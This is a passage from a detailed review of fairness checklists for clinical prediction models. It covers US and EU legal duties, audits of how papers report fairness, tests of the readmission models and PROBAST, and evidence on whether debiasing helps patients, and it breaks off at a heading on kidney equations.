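No US federal or EU law requires a hospital or developer to complete any of the checklists described so far, though a journal may require researchers to use TRIPOD+AI when they publish a prediction model. Some laws do impose duties that overlap with checklist items, and a hospital that has completed a checklist will find those duties easier to meet.

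### Discrimination law in US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly every hospital does. In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything that supports a clinical decision, from a language model to a paper flowchart. From May 2025, hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

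Whether a hospital's efforts are reasonable depends on its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A completed HEAAL assessment would be good evidence of such a process. But the rule does not require hospitals to test any subgroup, and it does not specify a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap between subgroups.

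The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, and it covers most clinical models because nearly every one uses age or sex. But a hospital that checked each tool for bias only on the characteristics it used as inputs would have missed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the cost-based algorithm did not use race. A checklist question about whether the label is a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure would have been more useful.

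The department also explained that the rule does not cover tools for administrative work, such as patient scheduling. Software that predicts which patients will miss appointments, leading a clinic to double-book them, would therefore fall outside the rule, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the clinic.

Enforcement is also weak. Under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give low priority to cases of "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Most algorithmic bias is unintended in this way. Patients are unlikely to bring many cases themselves, because those a model fails to flag seldom know that it scored them.

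### What software suppliers have to disclose

A hospital can't judge a tool's risks without information from the company that built it. ONC (2024), the federal office that runs the certification programme for health record software, changed its criteria for decision support so that suppliers whose certified software includes a predictive tool now have to describe the tool to users. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) lists required details including the intended use, the target patients, known risks, the training data and inputs, and how the supplier validated the tool on outside data. Suppliers also have to explain what they did to make the output fair and how fair it was in their own test data. They can mark fairness results from outside data as unavailable if they have none.

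These disclosures are close to what TRIPOD+AI recommends for journal articles, but they go to hospitals that may use the tool. The office, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed abolishing them in a rule known as HTI-5. It published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would delete all of these disclosures, which ASTP/ONC calls the "model card".

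The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reports that the office gave two reasons for proposing to drop model cards: a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nobody has shown that model cards improve care, but suppliers had to provide them only from the start of 2025, so hospitals had used them for about a year at the time of the proposal. A model card also can't help patients unless someone at the hospital reads it and acts on it, which the certification rule does not require.

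The proposal does not change the current duty until a final rule takes effect, so Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised suppliers to leave their existing disclosures in place. Runquist, writing in late November 2026, describes US federal requirements as being narrowed. If regulators drop the model card but keep the Section 1557 rule, hospitals will still have to look for discrimination, but with less information. They would have to obtain the details by contract, which is easier for a large hospital system than for a small clinic.

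### Device approval and accreditation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for cancer in scans. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe the patients in their data and report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity, among other subgroups. The second recommendation matches TRIPOD+AI's item on subgroup results. FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect more questions. Much hospital software never reaches the FDA. In 2016 Congress decided that some decision support software is not a device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice themselves.

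In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Hospitals that follow it ask suppliers how they tested for bias, check that the test patients resemble their own, and keep monitoring the tool. The coalition's own checklists contain very similar questions. The guidance was voluntary, so hospitals could ignore it without risking their accreditation. Making it a condition of accreditation would probably change more hospitals' behaviour than another checklist would, because many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments.

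### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about data than any of the US rules. Providers of high-risk systems have to use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. They also have to examine the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data. STANDING Together makes much the same recommendations about data. The Act also requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups, and it requires hospitals to monitor the systems they use.

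The Act also lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This could help developers in countries that restrict such data, but only if someone has recorded the information. Like the checklists, the Act sets no numerical threshold for how representative data must be.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to introduce them in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists by name, such as triage of emergency patients, and the August 2028 date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

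| Source of the duty | Who has to act | Closest checklist item | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals and others with federal funding | Identify groups at risk and reduce harm from the tool (HEAAL) | Binding; compliance due from May 2025 |
| US health IT certification | Suppliers of certified record software | Disclose training data, validation and fairness methods (TRIPOD+AI) | Binding, but proposed for repeal |
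| FDA draft guidance | Device manufacturers | Report subgroup performance (TRIPOD+AI) | Recommendation |
| Joint Commission guidance | Hospitals | Check for bias locally and monitor (Coalition for Health AI) | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Providers, and hospitals as users | Describe who is in the data, find gaps and plan for them (STANDING Together) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Can a hospital set a different threshold for each race?

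Nazer and colleagues recommend using different cut-offs for different groups when a model's errors differ between them. Doing this by race is legally risky in the United States.

In the earlier example, a model underestimates risk in group B, so the hospital treats patients in group B at scores of 10% or higher and patients in group A at 15% or higher. If one patient from each group has a score of 12%, the hospital treats the patient in group B, whose real risk is about 18%, but not the patient in group A, whose real risk is 12%. A statistician would say that the hospital applied the same standard of real risk to both patients, but a lawyer could say that it gave two patients with the same score different care because of their race.

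Section 1557 builds on Title VI, a civil rights law that bans race discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that universities had violated Title VI by considering applicants' race to increase diversity. That case was about admissions, not medicine, and a hospital could argue that its own aim is measurable and much more precise, and that it is correcting a known error in an instrument. An opponent could reply that the court rejected good intentions as an excuse for sorting people by race. The Section 1557 rule doesn't settle the question. It requires hospitals to look for tools that use race as an input and reduce the risk from them, but it neither bans those tools nor declares any particular use of race safe.

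So a hospital could face a complaint if it leaves a biased model alone or if it corrects the model in the most direct way, by setting separate thresholds by race. Recalibrating the scores separately by race has the same effect, so it doesn't avoid the problem. The legal case for separate thresholds is even weaker when the scores are already accurate and the hospital only wants equal sensitivity across races.

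It is safer to choose a better label, or to measure whatever race stands in for. Developers can also use race only while training the model, as Reitsma and colleagues did with Medicare payments. A court might still ask why they chose that formula, but no patient's score would depend on a recorded race. If a team believes race has to stay in the model, it should write down the reason and the evidence. Runquist gives criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry as a variable.

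Thresholds by age or sex are easier to defend, because doctors already use different normal ranges for men and women in some blood tests. EU law also bans race discrimination in healthcare, but the problem arises less often in Europe because many hospitals there don't record race and so can't base a threshold on it.

### What published studies report

People may follow a recommendation because of laws or professional habit. Researchers have begun to score published papers against TRIPOD+AI, which gives some idea of how strong that habit is.

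Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, scored 30 studies of models that predict how patients with oesophageal cancer will respond to treatment. Only five of the 30 (17%) considered fairness, for example by sex or race. Fairness was relevant, since 79% of the patients were men. Reporting was better overall, as the median paper met 65% of the items that applied to it, and 28 of the 30 clearly defined the model's inputs.

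*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) covers nine studies in which language models read pathology reports. One study fully reported what it had done about fairness, and six did not mention it. Shankar and colleagues also applied PROBAST+AI to the nine studies, and five got the best rating in every category. At least two studies must therefore have got the best ratings without mentioning fairness, so a good PROBAST+AI result does not show that the researchers considered it.

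Two further audits found no studies that described health inequalities or any method for addressing fairness. *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 17 studies, and *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored seven. All 24 studies came from China, and all but one were done at a single hospital or clinic. The researchers may have seen little reason to compare ethnic groups, but income, education and living in the countryside can affect care anywhere.

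| Audit | Studies | Addressed fairness | Published before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 9 | 1 in full | 1 |
| Pan and colleagues | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 7 | 0 | 3 |

That makes six of 63, or about 10%, although the auditors did not all score the same way. This is low for an item that authors can satisfy in one sentence. TRIPOD+AI covers subgroup results in a different item, so the figure does not measure how many authors tested their models in subgroups.

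That other item is difficult to audit because it combines overall performance with performance in subgroups. Zhong and colleagues gave all seven of their studies credit for it, and for the item on defining the outcome, which includes whether the researchers assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups. None of the seven papers mentioned inequalities, so the auditors probably gave credit for the main part of each item and overlooked the part about fairness. Future versions of the guideline could avoid this by making the fairness parts separate items.

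### Is the guideline too new to judge?

TRIPOD+AI came out in April 2024, so the 31 of the 63 studies published before that year could not have followed it. Many of the papers published in 2024 were probably finished before April too. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, audited 53 studies from 2020 to 2023 and marked the fairness item as not applicable. Low scores in these audits show that researchers rarely wrote about fairness, but they don't show that the guideline failed to change this.

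Papers from 2025 are a better test. The audits of hip fracture and incontinence models include seven of them, and none reported a method for addressing fairness. That is discouraging, but with so few papers, the share of all such papers that report one could be as high as 41% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval).

Time alone may not improve reporting either. The original TRIPOD guideline of 2015 asked authors to explain how they chose the size of their study. Partheniadis and colleagues scored 31 studies of conventional statistical models on this item, and none fully reported it, though all were published at least five years after the guideline. Of all 53 studies they examined, 16 stated that they followed TRIPOD and seven supplied a completed checklist. Only four appeared in journals that recommended the guideline to authors. Journals could change this quickly by refusing to review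 papers without a completed checklist. Authors might fill it in carelessly, but editors could at least return checklists that leave the fairness item blank.

### A specialist subject

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, found 467 papers on fairness in healthcare AI, but people who build ordinary clinical models seem to make little use of this work. Rountree and Lin, in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025), selected recent, influential papers on such models, 23 for cardiovascular disease and 22 for COVID-19. None of the 45 calculated a fairness metric. Six of the cardiovascular papers and two of the COVID-19 papers had separate models for men and women, and none had separate models by race or ethnicity.

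Rountree and Lin also report that in 92% of the cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the patients came from one group. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the data lack diversity, because a representative sample of the US population would also be more than half White. The absence of fairness metrics is more telling, although they searched for papers in November 2023, before TRIPOD+AI was published.

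The specialist papers also differ from hospital practice. All 467 used past data, and 308 of them (66%) used only public datasets. Public datasets are convenient because they often record race and sex, but results from them don't show how a tool performs on a hospital's own wards. Liu and colleagues found fewer than five papers each on family medicine and anaesthesiology. They also counted 200 papers (43%) that identified bias without offering a way to reduce it, which they consider a gap. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because techniques that change a model to reduce bias often fail on new patients, and a hospital can use a clear warning to restrict or reject a tool.

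Public information about approved devices is sparse too. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices approved up to 2023. The documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests for only 3.6% of devices, their age for 18.4%, and any socioeconomic information for fewer than 1%. Manufacturers may have told the FDA more than it published, but a hospital that wants to know whether a device works for its own patients has to rely on public information or what the manufacturer chooses to share.

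There is less evidence about hospitals. In 2022 the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centres, and only four said they considered racial bias when they developed or vetted algorithms, according to the health policy news organisation Tradeoffs (2023). Nong said it depended on whether a particular leader was personally concerned about racial inequity. The interviews came before the Section 1557 rule and most of the checklists, so practice may have improved since. But academic centres have more specialists than most hospitals, so the figure elsewhere was probably no higher.

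### Why teams leave it out

A Dutch study found the same difficulties in a team that cared a good deal about fairness, which suggests that indifference is not the only cause. In *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice*, Altamirano, Anadria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people connected with HealthEmove, a project in Amsterdam that is developing an app to let people carry their own health records between places and doctors. The app's intended users include refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented migrants.

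The interviews followed Fairness-to-Action, a framework of 22 questions about how a team gets from knowing about fairness to acting on it. The questions, which aren't about any particular model or metric, cover topics such as who in the project knows about fairness, who is responsible for it, how the team notices problems, and whether accuracy or efficiency sometimes takes priority over fairness.

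One obstacle was a lack of data. HealthEmove's privacy protections prevent the project team from reading users' records. To get an example of unequal performance to discuss in the interviews, the researchers instead trained a small model on data from 5,274 adults in a United Nations refugee survey. The model was about 21 percentage points more accurate for women aged 60 and over than for everyone else. The example was hypothetical, and the team couldn't check whether a real feature of the app would have a similar gap. Collecting more data is not an obvious answer, because privacy matters a great deal to undocumented migrants. The project could ask volunteers to share their details for testing, but people who distrust the authorities may be the least likely to agree.

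It was also unclear who was responsible. Several people, mostly in management, thought that technical staff, researchers or outside advisers had the relevant knowledge, but weren't sure what that knowledge was. Some argued that the people who build a system should not decide alone what is fair, and referred to independent oversight that did not exist yet. People shared information mostly in meetings and conversations, so it could easily be lost when someone left.

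The researchers dealt with this by making a table of the 22 tasks and the project's roles. For each task, they named exactly one role as accountable for the result and marked which others do the work, give advice or need to be told. The junior researcher had to carry out several tasks but was accountable for none, and depended on other people to get them done. This is a practical weakness in many of the checklists. A question such as "Have you tested the model in relevant subgroups?" does not help much if the person who fills in the form can't get the data or delay the launch. HEAAL and the Coalition for Health AI's forms are better here because they assign tasks to particular people.

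Responsibility is even harder to settle when several organisations are involved. A supplier has the training data, the hospital has the patients, and a regulator may see only a summary. Unless they agree on who checks for bias, each can reasonably assume that another has done it. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care*, a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* (2024), recommends ways for health facilities, developers and regulators to share the work.

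Finally, the people who did the work could expect little reward for it. HealthEmove's staff said the obstacles included limited time and competing priorities, and some said that speed or accuracy could outweigh fairness in practice. Some also associated reporting a problem with extra work, slower delivery and friction with colleagues. One said, "Behavior doesn't change unless there is a value for business." A team that never looks for a gap avoids the extra work, delays and friction, at least until a patient, journalist or regulator finds it.

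The interviewees rated the framework's questions highly, with averages of 4.4 for clarity, 4.4 for relevance and 4.2 for usability on a scale of 1 to 5. Three of the 11 had co-written the study, and without them the averages fell to 4.3, 4.2 and 4.0. The researchers then wrote a guide for the junior researcher, which listed the situations that call for action, what to record and whom to consult. Only the junior researcher and a close colleague assessed it. Altamirano and colleagues did not measure whether the team then tested for bias more often or built a fairer app.

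## Does a checklist find the bias that is there?

If a bias checklist works, models rated as worrying should have larger gaps between groups of patients than models rated as safe. Testing this requires both completing the checklist for a model and measuring the same model on patients. Such a pair of results seems to have been published only once, for models that predict which patients will return to hospital.

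### Four models on paper

Since 2012 Medicare has penalised hospitals with too many readmissions, so hospitals try to identify patients likely to come back within 30 days and offer them help, such as better discharge planning. In 2022 Wang and colleagues tried their checklist on four models that predict these readmissions. LACE and HOSPITAL are short point scores. Researchers had tested the third model, HATRIX, repeatedly over two and a half years. The fourth is part of the ACG system, a commercial product of Johns Hopkins, where most of Wang's team worked.

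One researcher rated each model from published papers, and at least two others checked the ratings. The team settled disagreements in meetings, sometimes after consulting experts. For each of the six sources of bias, a model got red for potential concern, green for limited concern, or yellow for unclear. LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns and HATRIX the fewest, while the Johns Hopkins model had the most unclear ratings.

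The team was concerned that all four models might underestimate risk in patients who struggle to get care, because readmission measures how much care people use rather than how much they need. The team also thought that LACE, with only four inputs, and HOSPITAL, with seven, might leave out something important. The Johns Hopkins model was developed using insurance claims, which show the prescriptions that patients collect, but many hospitals run it on their own records, which show the prescriptions that doctors write. Black patients are less likely to collect their prescriptions, so the switch could affect their scores more than other patients' scores.

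The team also found that no study had compared how well any of the four models worked in different racial or income groups. They warned that their ratings did not show that one model was better than another, only what a hospital should examine most closely.

### The same kind of model on 10.6 million discharges

Two years later, Wang and three co-authors made some of the missing comparisons. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested LACE, a modified HOSPITAL score and Medicare's readmission model on hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. The researchers ran the Medicare model with its published weights, then again after retraining it on half of the local records. In the table, "low income" means the patient lived in one of the state's poorest ZIP codes.

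| Model and state | False negative rate, White / Black | False positive rate, White / Black | False negative rate, other / low income | False positive rate, other / low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% / 63% | 11% / 16% | 71% / 65% | 11% / 15% |
| LACE, Florida | 71% / 60% | 12% / 18% | 70% / 64% | 12% / 16% |
| Modified HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% |
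| Modified HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% / 59% | 12% / 14% | 71% / 64% | 11% / 14% |
| Medicare, as published, Maryland | 34% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 32% / 26% | 45% / 51% |
| Medicare, as published, Florida | 47% / 28% | 34% / 47% | 44% / 38% | 35% / 40% |
| Medicare, retrained, Maryland | 31% / 26% | 31% / 35% | 30% / 27% | 31% / 35% |
| Medicare, retrained, Florida | 41% / 28% | 30% / 38% | 40% / 35% | 31% / 34% |

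In every row, the model missed more of the White and better-off patients who came back, and wrongly flagged more of the Black and low-income patients who didn't. The Medicare model missed fewer patients overall, largely because its cut-off flagged many more.

HOSPITAL was among the least biased models. Its racial gap in false positive rates was 2 percentage points in both Maryland and Florida, compared with 5 for LACE and between 4 and 13 for the Medicare model. According to the paper, false negatives are more worrying because a missed patient gets no extra help. The racial gap in false negative rates was smaller for HOSPITAL than for LACE in Maryland (7 points versus 10, before rounding) and slightly larger in Florida (12 versus 11).

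Some of the paper's other statistics are less reliable. It reports that HOSPITAL has the best calibration, based on the Brier score, which normally measures how far predicted risks are from what happened. But the Brier scores match the overall error rates to two decimal places in every group. The researchers appear to have calculated them from the yes/no flags instead of the predicted risks, so the scores add no information about calibration. The paper also gives a P value of 0.41 for LACE's 10-point racial gap in Maryland, which would mean chance could explain the gap. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the comparison includes nearly 200,000 readmissions.

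The gaps also varied widely between hospitals within each state. Some Florida hospitals had far wider gaps than the statewide average, and in Florida hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black, the direction of the bias reversed for LACE and HOSPITAL. In Maryland, the gaps shrank as the share of Black patients rose. The smaller gaps weren't necessarily good news, because in Maryland hospitals where over 70% of patients were Black, patients of both races had above-average readmission rates.

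### Did the checklist misjudge HOSPITAL?

The checklist may have found the bias that was there. It placed HOSPITAL among the two most worrying models partly because that model has so few inputs. Yet the Medicare model, which has more than 100, had a larger racial gap than HOSPITAL in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. The team had also feared that the models would miss a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, but they missed a smaller share.

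But the measurements may miss the problem that the checklist flagged, because they rely on recorded readmissions. A patient who was predicted to return counts as a false positive if they were ill enough to go back to hospital but stayed at home, or if they went to a hospital in another state. If this happens more often to Black patients, some of their false positives are people who needed care. The 2024 paper favours this explanation because Black and low-income patients had more chronic illness and longer stays. A hospital that relied on the false positive rates might withdraw help from its sicker patients.

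However, unrecorded need is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Of every 1,000 Black patients in Maryland, about 128 returned to hospital, and LACE wrongly flagged about 139 of those who did not. Their false positive rate would fall to the White patients' 11% only if roughly 50 of those 139 had needed readmission without the records showing it. This estimate assumes that the White patients' records missed nobody.

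Much of the pattern could arise without bias, because a group with more high-risk patients usually has fewer false negatives and more false positives at the same cut-off. In Florida, for example, 17.1% of Black patients returned to hospital, compared with 13.9% of White patients.

The paper doesn't report positive predictive value, but it can also be calculated from the published figures. Among patients whom LACE flagged in Maryland, about 25% of Black patients and 24% of White patients were readmitted. For HOSPITAL in Florida, the figures were about 38% and 29%. The Florida difference might mean that the same score represents a higher risk in Black patients, which is the kind of underestimate the checklist warned about. Or it might only mean that more Black patients scored well above the cut-off. Comparing readmission rates at each score would help settle this, but the study didn't include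 that comparison.

The study is a weak test of the checklist because it measured only two of the four models, the two that had raised the most concerns. Without results for HATRIX and the Johns Hopkins model, it can't show whether models with fewer checklist concerns have smaller gaps in practice.

The study's HOSPITAL score also differed from the one hospitals use. The state data had no blood results, so the researchers dropped two of the seven inputs, low haemoglobin and low sodium at discharge, and adjusted the scoring. One of the checklist team's concerns was that patients with better access to care get more tests, but the study's version of the score left out the test results behind that concern.

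Two of the checklist's questions look useful. The question about validation in subgroups exposed a gap in the research, which the 2024 study partly filled. The other is whether the training data represent the patients the hospital will use the model on. Retraining the Medicare model on local records cut its racial gap in false negative rates from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland, and from 18 to 13 in Florida.

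### Testing a checklist against later results

PROBAST, the 2019 predecessor of PROBAST+AI, has had the closest thing to a proper validity test. PROBAST rates flaws in studies, not algorithmic bias, but researchers could copy the test's design.

*Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler, Paulus, Kent and colleagues, 2021) studied models for heart disease, stroke and related conditions. Pairs of raters applied PROBAST to 102 models without knowing how the models had later performed, and research assistants applied a six-question version to 556. The team then measured how much each model's AUC changed when other studies tested it on new patients. They treated an AUC of 0.5, equivalent to random guessing, as zero, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 counted as losing half.

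The median loss was 0.9% for models with a low risk of bias and 11.7% for those with a high risk. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap was 16.8 percentage points. For a model that started with an AUC of 0.90, that is an AUC difference of about 0.07.

The ratings therefore help somewhat in predicting how models will perform elsewhere, but not very much for any single model. The AUC went up in at least a quarter of the tests of high-risk models. Only 28 tests were of low-risk models, compared with 1,113 of high-risk ones. PROBAST rated 98 of the first 102 models as high risk, so its ratings give a hospital little help in choosing between them. The study measured average performance, so it doesn't show whether models with good ratings work equally well for different groups.

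### Do two raters reach the same verdict?

A checklist can't be very accurate if its result depends on who fills it in. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the raters disagreed before they met, so the reliability of the ratings is unknown. There is much more evidence on the reliability of PROBAST, and most of it is discouraging.

The two raters in the study by Venema and colleagues gave the same overall verdict for 90% of models, but they would have agreed about 85% of the time if each had rated about 92% of models as high risk at random. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, measures only the agreement beyond chance. The raters achieved 5 of the remaining 15 percentage points, for a kappa of 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which drew on 139 reviews that had used PROBAST, found kappas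 of only 0.04 to 0.26 for the tool's four sections.

Training can help raters agree. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) had six people rate 20 studies using only the published instructions. The raters then discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, received a manual written for melanoma studies, and rated 22 more. Agreement on the overall verdict rose from 0.07 to about 0.48, measured with a statistic similar to kappa but better suited to cases where most ratings are the same. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that separately trained groups can each agree internally but reach different verdicts on the same studies.

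Reviews have disagreed about the risk of bias in studies of models that predict which women with diabetes in pregnancy will later develop type 2 diabetes. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* used PROBAST+AI and rated all of its studies as high risk. It reports that one earlier review using PROBAST found mostly low risk, while another using the same tool found more problems. Differences between raters and tools may have contributed to the disagreement, but they can't fully explain it because the reviews shared only about a third of their studies.

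Moons and colleagues considered earlier research on agreement between raters when they wrote PROBAST+AI. Their paper describes how a panel agreed on the questions but reports no test of how consistently people answer them. Assessors decide for themselves whether a "no" is serious enough to lower a rating, so they may disagree. Moons and colleagues also say that the ultimate assessment of fairness comes when a model is in daily use, so even a perfect PROBAST+AI rating would be provisional.

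CARE-CPM is closer to the subject. AHRQ commissioned it as an extension of PROBAST for models that use race or ethnicity. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* describes how the tool's developers tried it on several primary care models and then refined its questions with a Delphi panel. Neither step tests whether the tool's ratings match measured gaps between groups.

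### What a proper test would need

Researchers could reuse Venema and colleagues' design with a different outcome. Teams that had no part in writing the checklist would rate a set of models from the models' documentation, without seeing any results by group. For each model, they would predict which patients it serves badly and whether it overestimates or underestimates their risk. Other researchers would then measure the gaps between groups in new patients.

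A test of a checklist would have to include some fair models, because a checklist that raised concerns about every model would catch all the biased ones and still be useless. Wang and colleagues' question about the label raised a concern about all four of their models.

The outcome also has to be independent of the label, or the test will count a correct warning about label bias as a false alarm. For readmission models, researchers could contact a sample of patients a month after discharge, including those who were not readmitted, and assess whether they had needed hospital care.

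The test would need many models too. If raters using a checklist identified 16 of 20 biased models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 58% to 92%. Since few models have published results by patient group, researchers could build some with known faults, such as a bad label or a missing group of patients. Raters would then apply the checklist to the documentation for these models. Researchers should also include real models, because checklists, like debiasing techniques, might do better on purpose-built examples.

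Researchers could start more cheaply by finishing the comparison of readmission models. They could test HATRIX, the Johns Hopkins model and the full HOSPITAL score on hospital records that include blood results, and ask raters who haven't seen the 2024 findings to apply the checklist to the Medicare model.

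## Does following them change what happens to patients?

A bias checklist can help patients only indirectly. Someone has to complete it, notice a problem and get the model changed. The change has to reduce the model's errors for the group it served badly. Clinicians then have to treat those patients differently, in a way that benefits them.

An invented example shows how a checklist's benefit shrinks at each step before it reaches patients. A sepsis alert misses 40 of every 100 patients with sepsis in group B. The hospital completes a checklist, finds the gap and has the model retrained. The alert now misses 25, so staff get 15 more correct alerts and act promptly on nine of them. If early treatment saves one in ten of those patients, the hospital prevents about 0.9 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis in that group. If this lowered the death rate from 20% to 19.1%, a trial would need about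 30,000 such patients with the checklist and 30,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It is much easier to measure an earlier step, such as how many cases the alert misses, and assume that patients benefit.

Published tests of the main checklists have only rated models on paper or asked staff what they thought of the procedures and questions. None compared patients' care or health with and without the checklist. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (2026) reports that evidence for the effectiveness of equity safeguards is limited, particularly in triage and access to care. The closest evidence comes from studies of single checklist steps and of similar changes elsewhere in medicine.

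### Adjusting two models in New York

NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, has done much of what checklists recommend for hospitals. *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* (Mackin, Major and colleagues, 2025) examined two models in the system's electronic records, one for asthma and one for readmission. The asthma model was most biased by race and ethnicity, and the readmission model by type of insurance.

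The team tried two ways of adjusting the output. The first set a separate threshold for each group. The second, reject option classification, changed results based on a patient's group, but only for patients whose scores were close to the cut-off. An adjustment counted as successful if it brought every group's gap in false negative rates below 5 percentage points, reduced accuracy by less than 10% and changed the number of alerts by less than 20%. Only separate thresholds met all three conditions.

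Stating what counts as success is an improvement on most studies of debiasing. But all three conditions concern the model's output, and a hospital could meet them without helping anyone. Suppose nurses have time to phone 100 flagged patients a week, and the new thresholds raise weekly alerts from 100 to 119, so 19 patients get no call. If the nurses call the patients with the highest scores first, those 19 may be mostly the patients the lower threshold was meant to reach.

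Other research on debiasing also focuses on the model. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies and assessed the results by how much bias fell and how well the models still performed. Most of the studies in the reviews by AHRQ and by Gadhoumi and colleagues estimated effects from past records.

Even this early step can fail. In one of the 17 studies, attempts to recalibrate a heart disease model by group and equalise its error rates worsened both the gaps in error rates and the model's overall calibration. A study of postpartum depression had a better result. The records showed more depression among White women, but population surveys suggested that doctors were missing cases among Black women. The researchers therefore reweighted the data, which reduced the bias in the risk scores. More Black women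 would benefit only if someone then offered them an assessment and treatment.

### Fair scores and fair decisions

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) distinguishes an algorithm's output from the final decision, which a clinician usually makes. Grote and Keeling argue that a patient has grounds for complaint only if the final decision is unfair. A fair score doesn't guarantee a fair decision, because the person who reads it may be biased. They cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people recruited online judged criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. Participants tended to deviate from the score toward harsher judgments of Black defendants and more lenient judgments of White defendants. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare.

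Adam, Balagopalan and Alsentzer tested how a biased model's advice affects unbiased people in an experiment on mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. When a biased model recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts sent the police more often to African American and Muslim men. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased.

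A hospital that can't retrain a biased model may therefore be able to protect patients by rewording the model's output. But if staff can easily disregard a biased flag, they may also disregard a corrected one, and then fixing the model will change little.

A model can also perform unequally and still make care fairer. Doctors grade knee arthritis on x-rays with a scale developed in the 1960s among White British patients. The scale explains little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from x-rays of a more diverse group, and it explained much more of that extra pain. The x-ray grade influences who is offered surgery, so using the model might make more Black patients eligible.

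Grote and Keeling argue that if such a model turned out to be more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, a hospital could still use it if clinicians' final decisions were fair. That seems right, provided White patients don't get worse diagnoses than they would without the model. A checklist that assessed only equal accuracy would count the difference against the model. Kim and colleagues allow for such cases in HEAAL by separating the procedures for assessing the algorithm's fairness from those for assessing its effect on health equity.

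*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of 23 studies, points out that a model can work comparably for every group and still widen inequality if only well-funded academic centres have it. Suppose an alert lowers the death rate by two percentage points wherever hospitals use it, and 80% of patients in group A but only 40% in group B go to such hospitals. The death rate falls by 1.6 points in group A and 0.8 in group B. No test of the model would reveal this difference, because it comes from unequal access.

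### The equation that delayed kidney transplants

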